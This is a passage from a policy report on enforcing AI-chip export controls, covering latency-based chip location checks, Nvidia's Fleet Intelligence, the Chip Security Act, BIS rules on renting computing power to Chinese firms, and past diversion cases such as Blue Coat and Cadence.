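The auditor should send perhaps 20 messages and keep the fastest answer, because congestion can only add time. The landmark servers can also time messages between themselves to measure how fast the local network normally runs. This gives a tighter estimate of distance than the limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but unlike that limit, the estimate could be wrong if messages travel over an unusually fast private line.

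The auditor can also compare a slow chip with its neighbours. If every chip in a building takes 45 milliseconds to answer, the building probably has a poor connection. If 900 chips answer in 3 milliseconds and 100 that should be in the next row take 45, the auditor should ask to see those 100.

### Chips that don't answer, and answers that mislead

A chip can't respond while it is boxed, unplugged or off the internet, so the method would miss any diversion between export and installation. Avellar and Grunewald still rate its effectiveness as "High", the same as a site visit, and consider it not invasive. These ratings seem about right for chips that are installed and online.

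A chip's failure to respond is useful to an inspector if each chip has a deadline for its first response and must then respond regularly. Suppose a maker delivers 10,000 chips to a site in Johor. Three months later, 9,700 respond quickly, 100 respond slowly and 200 haven't responded at all. The inspector compares the responses with the maker's serial numbers and gets a list of 300 chips to look for. Some will be in a storeroom, and the owner can show them to the inspector.

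Regular checks would also make it harder for smugglers to pass an inspection and then ship the chips to China, as they reportedly did for DeepSeek. Within days, the chips would stop responding or respond too slowly. Regular checks could have revealed the same problem with the Nvidia rack listed in a Shanghai loan file up to a year before that file surfaced.

Adding network delay doesn't help a smuggler much, because it can only make a chip look further away. The auditor can set a maximum response time and treat any slower chip as unverified. Tampering with a landmark server is more dangerous, since a compromised server could report false times. An auditor should use several servers outside the countries under suspicion and compare their results.

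A stolen key would be an even worse problem, because a fast answer would no longer show that the chip itself was nearby. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and their prototype identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Until something like this works at scale, inspectors should also visit a random sample of the chips that answer quickly.

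### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, would cost under $1 million. Running the landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* bases the second figure on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each.

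IAPS's 2024 report gave a much lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up the whole system and run it for several years. It assumed a few dozen servers at no more than $6,500 a year each. That might be enough to show that chips aren't in China, but locating them more precisely would take more servers. Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, is small compared with the value of the chips. It would buy about 47 AI servers at the $264,108 price on the Shanghai customs form.

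Developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, using servers from Google's cloud service as landmarks. The prototype suggests that existing chips need only new software. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documents, the chips already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimated that a full system could take as little as six months, while a major change to a chip's design usually takes two or three years.

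### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this job. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, mainly to help data centre operators keep their chips running well. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects readings such as power use, temperature, workload and memory errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change anything on the server. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can see what it collects.

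Fleet Intelligence also runs attestation, daily or on demand. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware. A pass means the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

This works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100 or H200 but can't attest its identity, which leaves out most of the chips in the older smuggling cases. The H100 prototype suggests Nvidia could extend attestation to these chips.

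Attestation identifies the chip but doesn't locate it. Nvidia's technical description says servers are grouped by the site where the customer enrolled them, and doesn't mention measuring how long they take to respond. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has developed software that estimates location partly from network delays. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on this, starting with Blackwell and using its own servers as reference points.

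An auditor needs to know how the reported location was determined. A location the operator typed in is no better evidence than the operator's own inventory. The location is independent evidence if Nvidia's servers measured the delay and BIS can see the measurements. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia hasn't said how it will verify locations during audits.

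The software was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to require it from companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia as going further on 30 November by requiring the software for "non-US Neocloud providers" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) to support BIS audits.

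Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse. The requirement also doesn't seem to cover buyers that aren't cloud companies, so a front company could avoid it by claiming to want servers for its own research.

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software currently covers more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025. The CBS figure doesn't show how many of the covered chips are abroad or how many can attest. Outside the new requirements, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, so BIS can't assume that Nvidia knows where all the covered chips are.

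### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026.

On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill, with minimal changes, in the annual defence package. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had signed off the day before. Congress still has to release the final text and pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill will very probably become law.

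*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House committee passed. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

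The bill allows inspections or signed company declarations in place of delay-based checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's effect therefore depends largely on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. A signed declaration would add little to the end-user statements that smugglers allegedly falsify already. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found delay-based checks to be the cheapest option.

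Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which give a host time to prepare, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait. The original bill allowed 180 days, and a software check could probably be ready in that time.

Another gap in the committee's text is that it covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. A smuggler who poses as an ordinary American customer, as the buyers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly did, won't install a security mechanism before exporting the chips. Makers would therefore have to put the software on every chip they sell, including those sold domestically.

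### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

Nvidia first objected that the method wouldn't work. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarises a Semafor report in which former congressional staff recalled Nvidia telling them at a 2025 meeting that locating chips would take entirely new technology, which would be easy to fool. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

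Foster says Nvidia's representatives took a different view in private, telling him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. But the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own decision to rely on Fleet Intelligence for audits make it hard to argue that the idea is infeasible.

The complaint that the method is untested is fairer. A method that works on a few chips could still produce too many false alarms across a large fleet. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million compliant chips, BIS would have 10,000 to investigate. The Commerce Department could measure the false-alarm rate by running a trial at data centres where inspectors have already counted the chips.

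Security is a more serious concern. Data centre operators try to keep outsiders away from their servers, and this method requires them to open a regular connection to someone else's computers. A flaw in the software could expose many data centres at once. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the checks, replies that they need only a software update and introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out flaws in the software. Publishing the code and limiting the chip to answering one kind of message would reduce the risk. Operators that keep their servers off the internet for security would need inspections instead.

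### Reporting a location and switching off a chip

Much of the dispute is about what the technology might lead to. After China's internet regulator raised suspicions about back doors in 2025, Nvidia said its chips had no back doors, which are hidden ways into a system, and no kill switches, which let someone disable a system remotely. Its chief security officer argued that building them in "would be a gift to hackers".

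A location check can be done with the owner's knowledge and doesn't require the power to disable the chip. It reveals roughly how far away the chip is without exposing the data the chip is processing. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip. The Chip Security Act wouldn't give anyone the power to do so either.

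Foreign customers may still worry about future updates, because a chip that reports to an American company and accepts its updates could later receive one that stops it from running without permission. A bank in Kuala Lumpur might prefer a supplier that Washington can't pressure, even if it doesn't believe its chips have a kill switch today. If enough customers thought this way, the checks would help Huawei and leave the United States with less influence over where AI chips go.

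This worry has some basis. Foster has said he will introduce a bill next year requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they can connect. IAPS's report also discusses disabling or slowing chips whose location nobody can verify. Supporters are right that a location check isn't a kill switch, but some of them want to add one.

Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's, and buyers in Malaysia already need a licence whether or not their chips can report a location. IAPS argues that location checks could reduce the need for such broad restrictions. BIS could test this by offering faster licences to buyers that accept the checks. Congress could also address the fear of a kill switch by stating in the law that the location system may not disable chips.

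Network delays are another reason to keep reporting a chip's location separate from controlling whether it runs. If a damaged undersea cable forced a Malaysian data centre's traffic onto a longer route, thousands of chips that had not moved could suddenly respond too slowly to be verified. The operator would get a call from an auditor if the system only reported locations, but the data centre would shut down if the chips needed a verified location to run.

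## Auditing computing power that is rented out

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Johor even when the person using it is in Shenzhen. To find that person, an auditor has to examine the data centre's customers and work out how much computing power each one gets.

### Why renting escaped the controls

BIS had long advised that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR, reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

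BIS's October 2023 rule applied to advanced chips sent almost anywhere "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The regulation's example is a Chinese cloud company located in another country. The rule plainly covered a Chinese company that bought servers for its own building in Malaysia. It was much less clear whether the rule covered a Malaysian company that bought the same servers and rented them to the Chinese company.

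Many companies built data centres on the assumption that US export controls didn't cover renting out computing power. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put investment by the largest cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. Chinese customers had reserved much of this capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years. At least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. All of this was legal at the time, and would have been even if the data centres had been in the United States.

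BIS gave little sign that it disagreed. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told genuine data centre operators that they didn't have to stop using their chips "until further notice".

### What section 744.24 requires

BIS gave notice in November, when it added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre rents or will rent more than 12 million TPP of computing power to covered companies. As in the 2023 rule, a covered company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

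The threshold applies to what the data centre rents to these customers, whatever the size of the delivery. If a data centre in Frankfurt already rents 800 H100s to a Shenzhen company, its supplier needs a licence to send it even one more server. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that "linked data centers" count together if a physical or digital network lets them operate as a single pool. A customer with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta would therefore exceed the threshold if the two sites shared its work.

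The threshold also applies to chips that are already installed, and the supplier has to warn the operator about this at the time of sale.

Operators that were already renting a "significant volume" to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. A&O Shearman points out that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. It is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies in December and has heard nothing by the deadline. A possible penalty under the rule is "future export restrictions", which could mean that the operator keeps its chips but can't buy more.

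The exception for recommender systems covers ranking content, such as social media posts, and suggesting products. It doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

If a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, BIS counts it as the main user, and the 2023 rule applies. This test can apply to very small sites. A data centre that has 200 H100s and rents 150 to one Chinese company is far below 12 million TPP, but on BIS's reading its supplier needed a licence. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

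Nvidia has told its partners that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Meeting that condition would satisfy the 50 per cent test but not section 744.24. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the threshold, and still meet Nvidia's condition.

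### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and an H100's rating is 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that rating gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. A B200 is rated at about 36,000, so only 334 are needed to pass the threshold. National Law Review calculates that four racks of the newer GB300 would also be enough.

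An auditor can get a chip's rating wrong by using the wrong line of its specifications. Under the official definition, which Gomsa (2026) reprints, the rating is based on the chip's speed for dense matrices and is the highest value across all the bit lengths the chip supports. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros that the chip can skip. Using the sparse figure for an H100 would double its rating and make a lawful customer appear to exceed the limit.

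The threshold is low for a commercial data centre. At 1.25 kilowatts each, 758 H100s need a little under 1 megawatt. In guidance from May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The threshold is also fixed, so it will amount to fewer chips with each new generation unless BIS raises it.

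### Identifying the tenants

The auditor starts with a list of the data centre's tenants, the customers that rent its computing power. The contracts should name them all, but it is worth checking them against the login accounts and the payments received. If a company pays every month but has no contract, the auditor should find out why.

The auditor then finds each tenant's ultimate parent, as in a check before a sale. The auditor has to check control as well as ownership, because BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed, for example, split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. A search for its current shareholders might find no Chinese parent, so the auditor would also need to ask who appoints its directors, who lent it money and who can cancel its contracts.

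The rule may cover a tenant even if it has no Chinese owner or manager. Holland & Knight reports that the rule extends to customers that train AI models for a covered company or supply models to one. Suppose a start-up in Kuala Lumpur rents 800 H100s and works only on a contract for a Beijing laboratory. The data centre has no dealings with the laboratory, but it is providing computing power for a covered company, so it needs to know about the contract.

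The auditor therefore has to ask large tenants who their own customers are. Some will refuse, perhaps because they have promised confidentiality. A refusal is a red flag, which creates a presumption that the data centre's supplier knows of a violation. Because one refusal could stop deliveries to the data centre, it has a strong reason to require disclosure in its contracts with tenants.

The auditor then adds up the computing power of all the covered tenants. Some lawyers describe the threshold as applying to "a company" and others to "companies", so it is safer to count the tenants together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s, none exceeds the limit alone, but together they have 14.2 million TPP.

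### Reconciling the records

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing a cloud company's allocation logs, bills and usage data to find out how much computing each customer has had. The allocation logs record which chips the operator assigned to each customer and when. They were considering a limit on total computing work, but the same records can be used to check a limit on capacity.

In this invented example, an operator in Johor has 2,000 H100s. One tenant is a games studio in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The auditor examines its records covering 90 days, or 2,160 hours.

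| Record | Figure for the studio | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 400 H100s reserved | 6.3 million TPP |
| Bills | 1,620,000 chip-hours | 750 chips on average, or 11.9 million TPP |
| Allocation log | 1,000 chips for 67.5 days, then none | 15.8 million TPP |
| Power meters on the studio's racks | Peak of 1,200 kW | About 960 chips at 1.25 kW each |

The contract suggests that the studio has about half as many chips as the limit allows. The bills show that it used far more than it reserved, but its average of 750 chips is still just under the limit, so an auditor who had only the bills would have cleared the operator. Only the log shows that the studio had 1,000 chips at once, which is over the limit.

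The operator could rewrite the log to show 750 chips for the whole 90 days, which would match the bills. But 750 chips would draw only about 940 kilowatts, well short of the 1,200 on the meters. Power use also depends on the cooling and on how hard the chips are working, so it is a rough measure that could expose a gap of 250 chips here but not a gap of 10.

All of these records belong to the operator, so the auditor needs some evidence from elsewhere. The studio can confirm its bills, and the electricity company can supply the total for the building. The auditor can also check that the whole site adds up:

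2,000 chips × 2,160 hours = 4,320,000 chip-hours

Suppose the operator billed its customers for 3,500,000 chip-hours and recorded another 400,000 as idle time or maintenance. The remaining 420,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, and would be enough to run 194 chips for the entire period. The operator may keep poor records, or it may have left a customer out of them. If the building's electricity use suggests that those chips were busy, the auditor should ask who was using them.

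The figure of 2,000 chips has to come from an inspector's count, because the operator's records could balance and still omit some of its machines.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that operators submit usage reports twice a year, and would limit the audits to large customers in high-risk places. They rate the method's effectiveness as "Medium" and its demands for access as "Relatively Invasive". No one yet uses it to enforce export controls. Reports every six months would be a slow way to enforce the new threshold, because a tenant could exceed it in January and finish its work by March. The operator's software could instead warn staff before it assigns a chip that would take the covered tenants over the threshold.

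### Capacity and work done

The same records show how much work the chips did. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the customer's software achieves. An H100's peak on 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations per second. If 750 H100s run for 90 days at 40 per cent of that peak, the total is:

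989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 750 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about seven times what OpenAI reported using to train GPT-3 in 2020. The total depends heavily on the utilisation figure, which an operator may have to estimate from power use. At 30 per cent utilisation, it would be 1.7 × 10²⁴.

The rule limits capacity rather than this total. Capacity is the computing power available to covered companies at any one time. The difference matters because a customer can make up for having few chips by using them for longer.

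| H100s | Time | Operations at 40 per cent | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 750 | 1 year | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 7,500 | 9 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes, about ten times |

A patient Chinese laboratory could therefore do a great deal of work without anyone needing a licence. But a year is a long time in AI development, and a laboratory limited to 750 H100s could run few large experiments at once. A capacity limit is also easier to apply than a limit on total work, because the operator knows how many chips it will assign but learns only afterwards how much work they did.

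The total still helps an auditor understand what a tenant is doing. Hundreds of chips running steadily for weeks would fit a large training run and be odd for a company that claimed to need them for an occasional design project. The total can't establish the purpose by itself, so an auditor checking the recommender exception would also need to look at the tenant's software or what the finished system produces. A size limit also won't catch uses that need fairly little computing power, and Avellar and Grunewald note that these may include some of the most worrying ones, such as weapons development.

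### What one operator's records can't show

Suppose five unconnected operators each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. No operator exceeds the threshold of 12 million TPP, but the company rents 3,500 chips in total, with a combined computing power of more than four times the threshold. All five operators could be within the law, because the rule counts computing power by data centre or linked group.

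The answer might change if the customer used its own software to run one job across all five sites. BIS includes digital links in its definition, so it could argue that the sites form a single pool. But each operator would see only encrypted traffic leaving its building and would not know that the other four were involved.

Subletting can also hide the users of computing power from an auditor. A Singapore reseller might rent 2,000 H100s and divide them among 50 customers. The data centre's log would show one tenant, whose name and parent company pass every check. The reseller has the records of who logs in, so the auditor must either examine those too or require the reseller to hire its own auditor. If one of the customers also sublets, the auditor has another set of records to find.

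Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about their customers, much as banks share signs of fraud. Each provider could report every large customer's ultimate parent company, the peak number of chips the customer rented, and the dates. Someone could then add up the figures for each parent company and spot one that had split its work among several providers.

The reports would considerably reduce customers' privacy. They wouldn't need to include a customer's code or data, but the dates and quantities are themselves sensitive. If a company goes from 500 chips to 5,000 in March, its rivals could guess that it has started to train a large model and roughly when it will finish. Operators would also learn who their competitors' best customers were. A foreign bank might not want a US agency to have any of this information.

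Replacing company names with codes wouldn't help much if the codes came from registration numbers. Company registers are public in many countries, so anyone could run every number through the same process and match the results. It would be better to send the reports to one trusted body that tells operators only that a customer needs a closer look. If operators reported only covered companies and tenants whose ownership is unclear, most customers would stay out of the system, but so would any front company that had passed the ownership check.

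For now, such a system would mostly produce leads, because spreading work across unconnected operators isn't clearly a violation. BIS would have to set a limit for each customer before the shared totals could show whether anyone had broken the rules.

### The Remote Access Security Act

It isn't certain that BIS has the legal power to do all this. Congress wrote the underlying law to control exports of goods, software and technology. BIS applies that law to rented computing power by treating a change in a chip's use as a transfer of the chip. WilmerHale notes that BIS previously supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expressly allow it to restrict remote access to controlled technology. An operator fighting a penalty could argue that BIS wouldn't have wanted a new law if it already had the power.

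The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. It had passed an earlier version in the previous Congress. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, argued that controls on physical exports didn't apply to remote access and left China with "a real tool to sidestep" them (Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). The Senate hasn't voted on the bill. If it doesn't vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

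The Act could also help with computing power rented inside the United States. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 doesn't cover American data centres, because their chips haven't been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to the 5,000 chips it rents in Malaysia could try to rent 5,000 in Texas. US authorities can inspect a site in Texas far more easily than one in Malaysia, but they would still need a rule to enforce.

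### G42 and the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a different arrangement from Malaysia or Singapore. In July 2026 BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, under an agreement that also commits the UAE to invest in American data centres. Legal 500 explains that the exemption applies when the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Other buyers in the UAE generally need a licence, but BIS will presume that it should approve their applications.

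Approved companies still have to follow section 744.24. An approved cloud company in Abu Dhabi could receive 10,000 chips without a licence, but it would need one to rent 1,000 H100s to a company from Shenzhen. Since BIS no longer reviews each delivery to an approved company, tenant checks are the main way to discover such a rental. It is also unclear whether customers that rent chips count as "end users", who must be on the list. BIS should settle this, because a cloud company would have very few customers if all of them had to be on the list.

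G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, has announced an "assurance compute framework" for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026 that the framework was still under development and aimed to make the use of computing power more transparent. The framework could be valuable if it gives outside auditors the allocation logs and lets them compare the totals with a physical count of the chips. If G42 only certifies its own customers, the framework will have the same problem as an inventory written by the data centre itself, because no outsider will have checked the records.

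### The case for the rule and the objections

The argument for controlling rentals is that a Chinese laboratory wants chips for their computing power, which it can get over the internet. If renting is unrestricted, a ban on shipping the chips mainly determines which country they are installed in. The worldwide scope makes sense for the same reason. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot was apparently trying to rent chips in Europe, so a rule that covered only Southeast Asia would have been easy to avoid.

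Cloud companies object that they can't tell what the rule requires. They have to guess what counts as a "significant volume", and BIS says some of them were breaking a 2023 rule that they thought didn't apply. Some signed contracts for five years or more when BIS's published advice suggested that renting was lawful. The companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment to BIS.

These complaints seem fair. BIS could address most of them, without weakening the control, if it defined the volume, let operators continue while it considers their applications, and said how it will treat contracts signed in good faith. The rule's unusual origin may have contributed to these problems. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had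 "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The rule has also been expensive. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled in just over two weeks. The firm expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and rent foreign chips to run them. Renting those chips would still require a licence above the threshold, since the rule covers both training and running models.

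US policies on chip sales and remote access are easier to reconcile than some critics suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found mixed signals in January, when BIS reopened a route for H200 sales to China while Congress was moving to restrict remote access. But BIS now reviews both H200 sales and large rentals case by case, and the January rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their own remote users.

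China's foreign ministry called the new US rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese interests. Host countries have been more careful. Malaysia's trade ministry said it welcomed data centres but wouldn't let anyone use the country to get around export controls. Still, Malaysia stands to lose customers because of the rule, and data centre operators in Johor now need American permission for rentals that operators in Texas can agree to freely. Malaysian officials may be less willing to open company records to US auditors while this difference remains.

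## Controlling the end use of software, design tools and AI models

An auditor of rented computing power can start by counting chips, but this method doesn't work for software. A buyer can copy a program onto a second computer and leave the original in place, so an inspector who visited the first computer would find nothing wrong.

AI models are just as easy to copy. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection.

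A software supplier often stays in touch with the user after the sale, while a chip maker separated from the user by several resellers usually can't. The user may need a new licence key each year, download updates, ask for technical support or log in to an account. Each contact can leave a record of who made it and from where. Comparing these records with the name on the contract can reveal diversion.

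### Blue Coat's web filters in Syria

Blue Coat Systems, a California company, made devices that monitor and block web traffic. Almost everything made in the United States needed a licence to be exported to Syria. Blue Coat sold its devices in the Middle East through a Dubai distributor, Computerlinks FZCO, which had to name the end user on every order.

Computerlinks ordered 19 devices from Blue Coat between October 2010 and May 2011, saying that 14 were for Iraq's telecommunications ministry and five for an Afghan internet provider. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Computerlinks FZCO*, Computerlinks knew all 19 were going to Syria. Its emails and shipping documents named Syria, and a payment came from there. In April 2011 it also gave technical support to help the Syrian user monitor individuals' web activity and stop them from getting around censorship.

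Blue Coat received only the false names, but it also had evidence that didn't come through Dubai, because the installed devices sent automatic status messages to its servers. *Behind Blue Coat*, by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports that the company acknowledged this but said it didn't monitor where the messages came from. An internet address usually shows which country a message came from, so a simple search would probably have found the devices.

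Outsiders investigated instead. In October 2011 the activist group Telecomix published 54 gigabytes of what appeared to be the devices' logs. Blue Coat first denied selling to Syria, then conceded that 13 of the 14 devices sold for use in Iraq had ended up in Syria. Citizen Lab scanned the internet addresses of Syria's state telecommunications company and identified four devices besides the 15 or so that other researchers had found. It recognised them partly by their security certificates and logout pages.

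Records from the Bureau of Industry and Security suggest why Blue Coat's count was too low. The bureau's *Order Relating to Aiman Ammar, Rashid Albuni, Engineering Construction & Contracting Co* describes another order in June 2011 for three devices supposedly going to a Turkish company, which brings the total meant for Syria to 22. A search of sales to Iraq would have missed the last eight, but the status messages could have revealed any device that was online.

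Computerlinks paid $2.8 million, twice the value of the goods in its three orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2013) noted that this was the most the law allowed. The company also had to hire outside consultants for three audits. BIS set a $7 million penalty for the people and companies behind the Syrian orders, but suspended all except $250,000 of it.

Blue Coat said that it had no kill switch and that the devices in Syria could no longer use its online filtering service. Citizen Lab tested this in July 2012 with newly created websites and found no sign that the devices were still exchanging information with the company. Without updates, the filters would gradually become less useful, but Blue Coat would also lose the messages it could have used to locate the devices.

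The Syrian company kept its equipment running, and in early 2013 the same buyers ordered replacement hard drives from a US company, claiming they were for use in Dubai. The drives cost $884 in total, and some were for machines from the earlier shipments. A supplier that asks for the serial number of the broken machine before sending a spare part gets another chance to notice a diversion.

Outsiders could find these devices because they were connected to the public internet. Citizen Lab's *Some Devices Wander by Mistake* describes a later scan that found Blue Coat equipment on public networks in 83 countries, including Iran. The same method wouldn't find a design program on an engineer's office computer.

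### Cadence's design tools under another name

Cadence Design Systems, of San Jose, sells software and hardware for designing chips and testing the designs before manufacture. In February 2015 BIS put the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List. China's Central Military Commission leads the university, which had used American chips in supercomputers that US officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day.

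Cadence kept supplying the university for more than five years under the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC). In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), it pleaded guilty to conspiracy and admitted at least 56 illegal exports, worth about $45.3 million. The *Information*, the department's charging document, lists them as 32 sales or loans of hardware, 17 exports of software and seven of design technology.

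CSCC was little more than another name for the university, NUDT. Cadence's customer database listed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, while the university had an address at 54 Deya Road. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed hardware on the campus and emailed licence keys to university addresses. University staff downloaded software from Cadence's website. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

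Cadence had only one export control officer until 2019. In mid-2020 a change in BIS's rules on military users prompted Cadence's compliance staff to review Chinese customers. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files contained the university email addresses and showed that the hardware was on the campus. Cadence dropped CSCC in September 2020.

The staff could have made much the same search in 2015. A smuggler can invent an end user on a form, but the real user needs a working email address to receive the licence key. Some of CSCC's contacts used free email accounts, which would have been harder to trace, but enough used the university's accounts for the search to work.

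After finding the problem, Cadence agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. It confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, checked its addresses and had it sign a certificate promising to keep listed organisations from using the tools. These checks did not reveal the connection between the two customers, although the head of CSCC had just written to a Cadence executive that CSCC "is effectively" Phytium.

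Cadence's annual inventory audit nearly exposed this. A sales employee named the same NUDT professor as the contact for both customers. A colleague replied that the two were the same customer but needed separate audit documents because they had different names in the system. The professor would have received one email with two attachments. When an audit asks customers to confirm their own inventory, someone needs to check who is answering.

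The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) subpoenaed Cadence in February 2021. Cadence stopped supplying Phytium in March, and BIS put Phytium on the Entity List in April. Cadence received criminal penalties of about $117.8 million and three years' probation. BIS imposed its own penalty of $95 million, part of which counted towards the criminal fine.

Cadence's records were good evidence of who had the tools, but a download log doesn't show what chip someone designed with them. An auditor would need to see the design files to find that out, and a military university is unlikely to share them.

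### Spyware and the supplier's own audits

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. The supplier usually knows which agency it is selling to, but it is harder for the supplier to find out whether an agency that said it was pursuing terrorists is spying on journalists.

Suppliers say they check end use themselves. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, said in its 2021 transparency report that it investigated complaints, could require customers to provide usage logs, and had cut off five customers since 2016. But it also said it couldn't normally see whom its customers were targeting. It would therefore depend on complaints, and most people with spyware on their phones don't know it is there.

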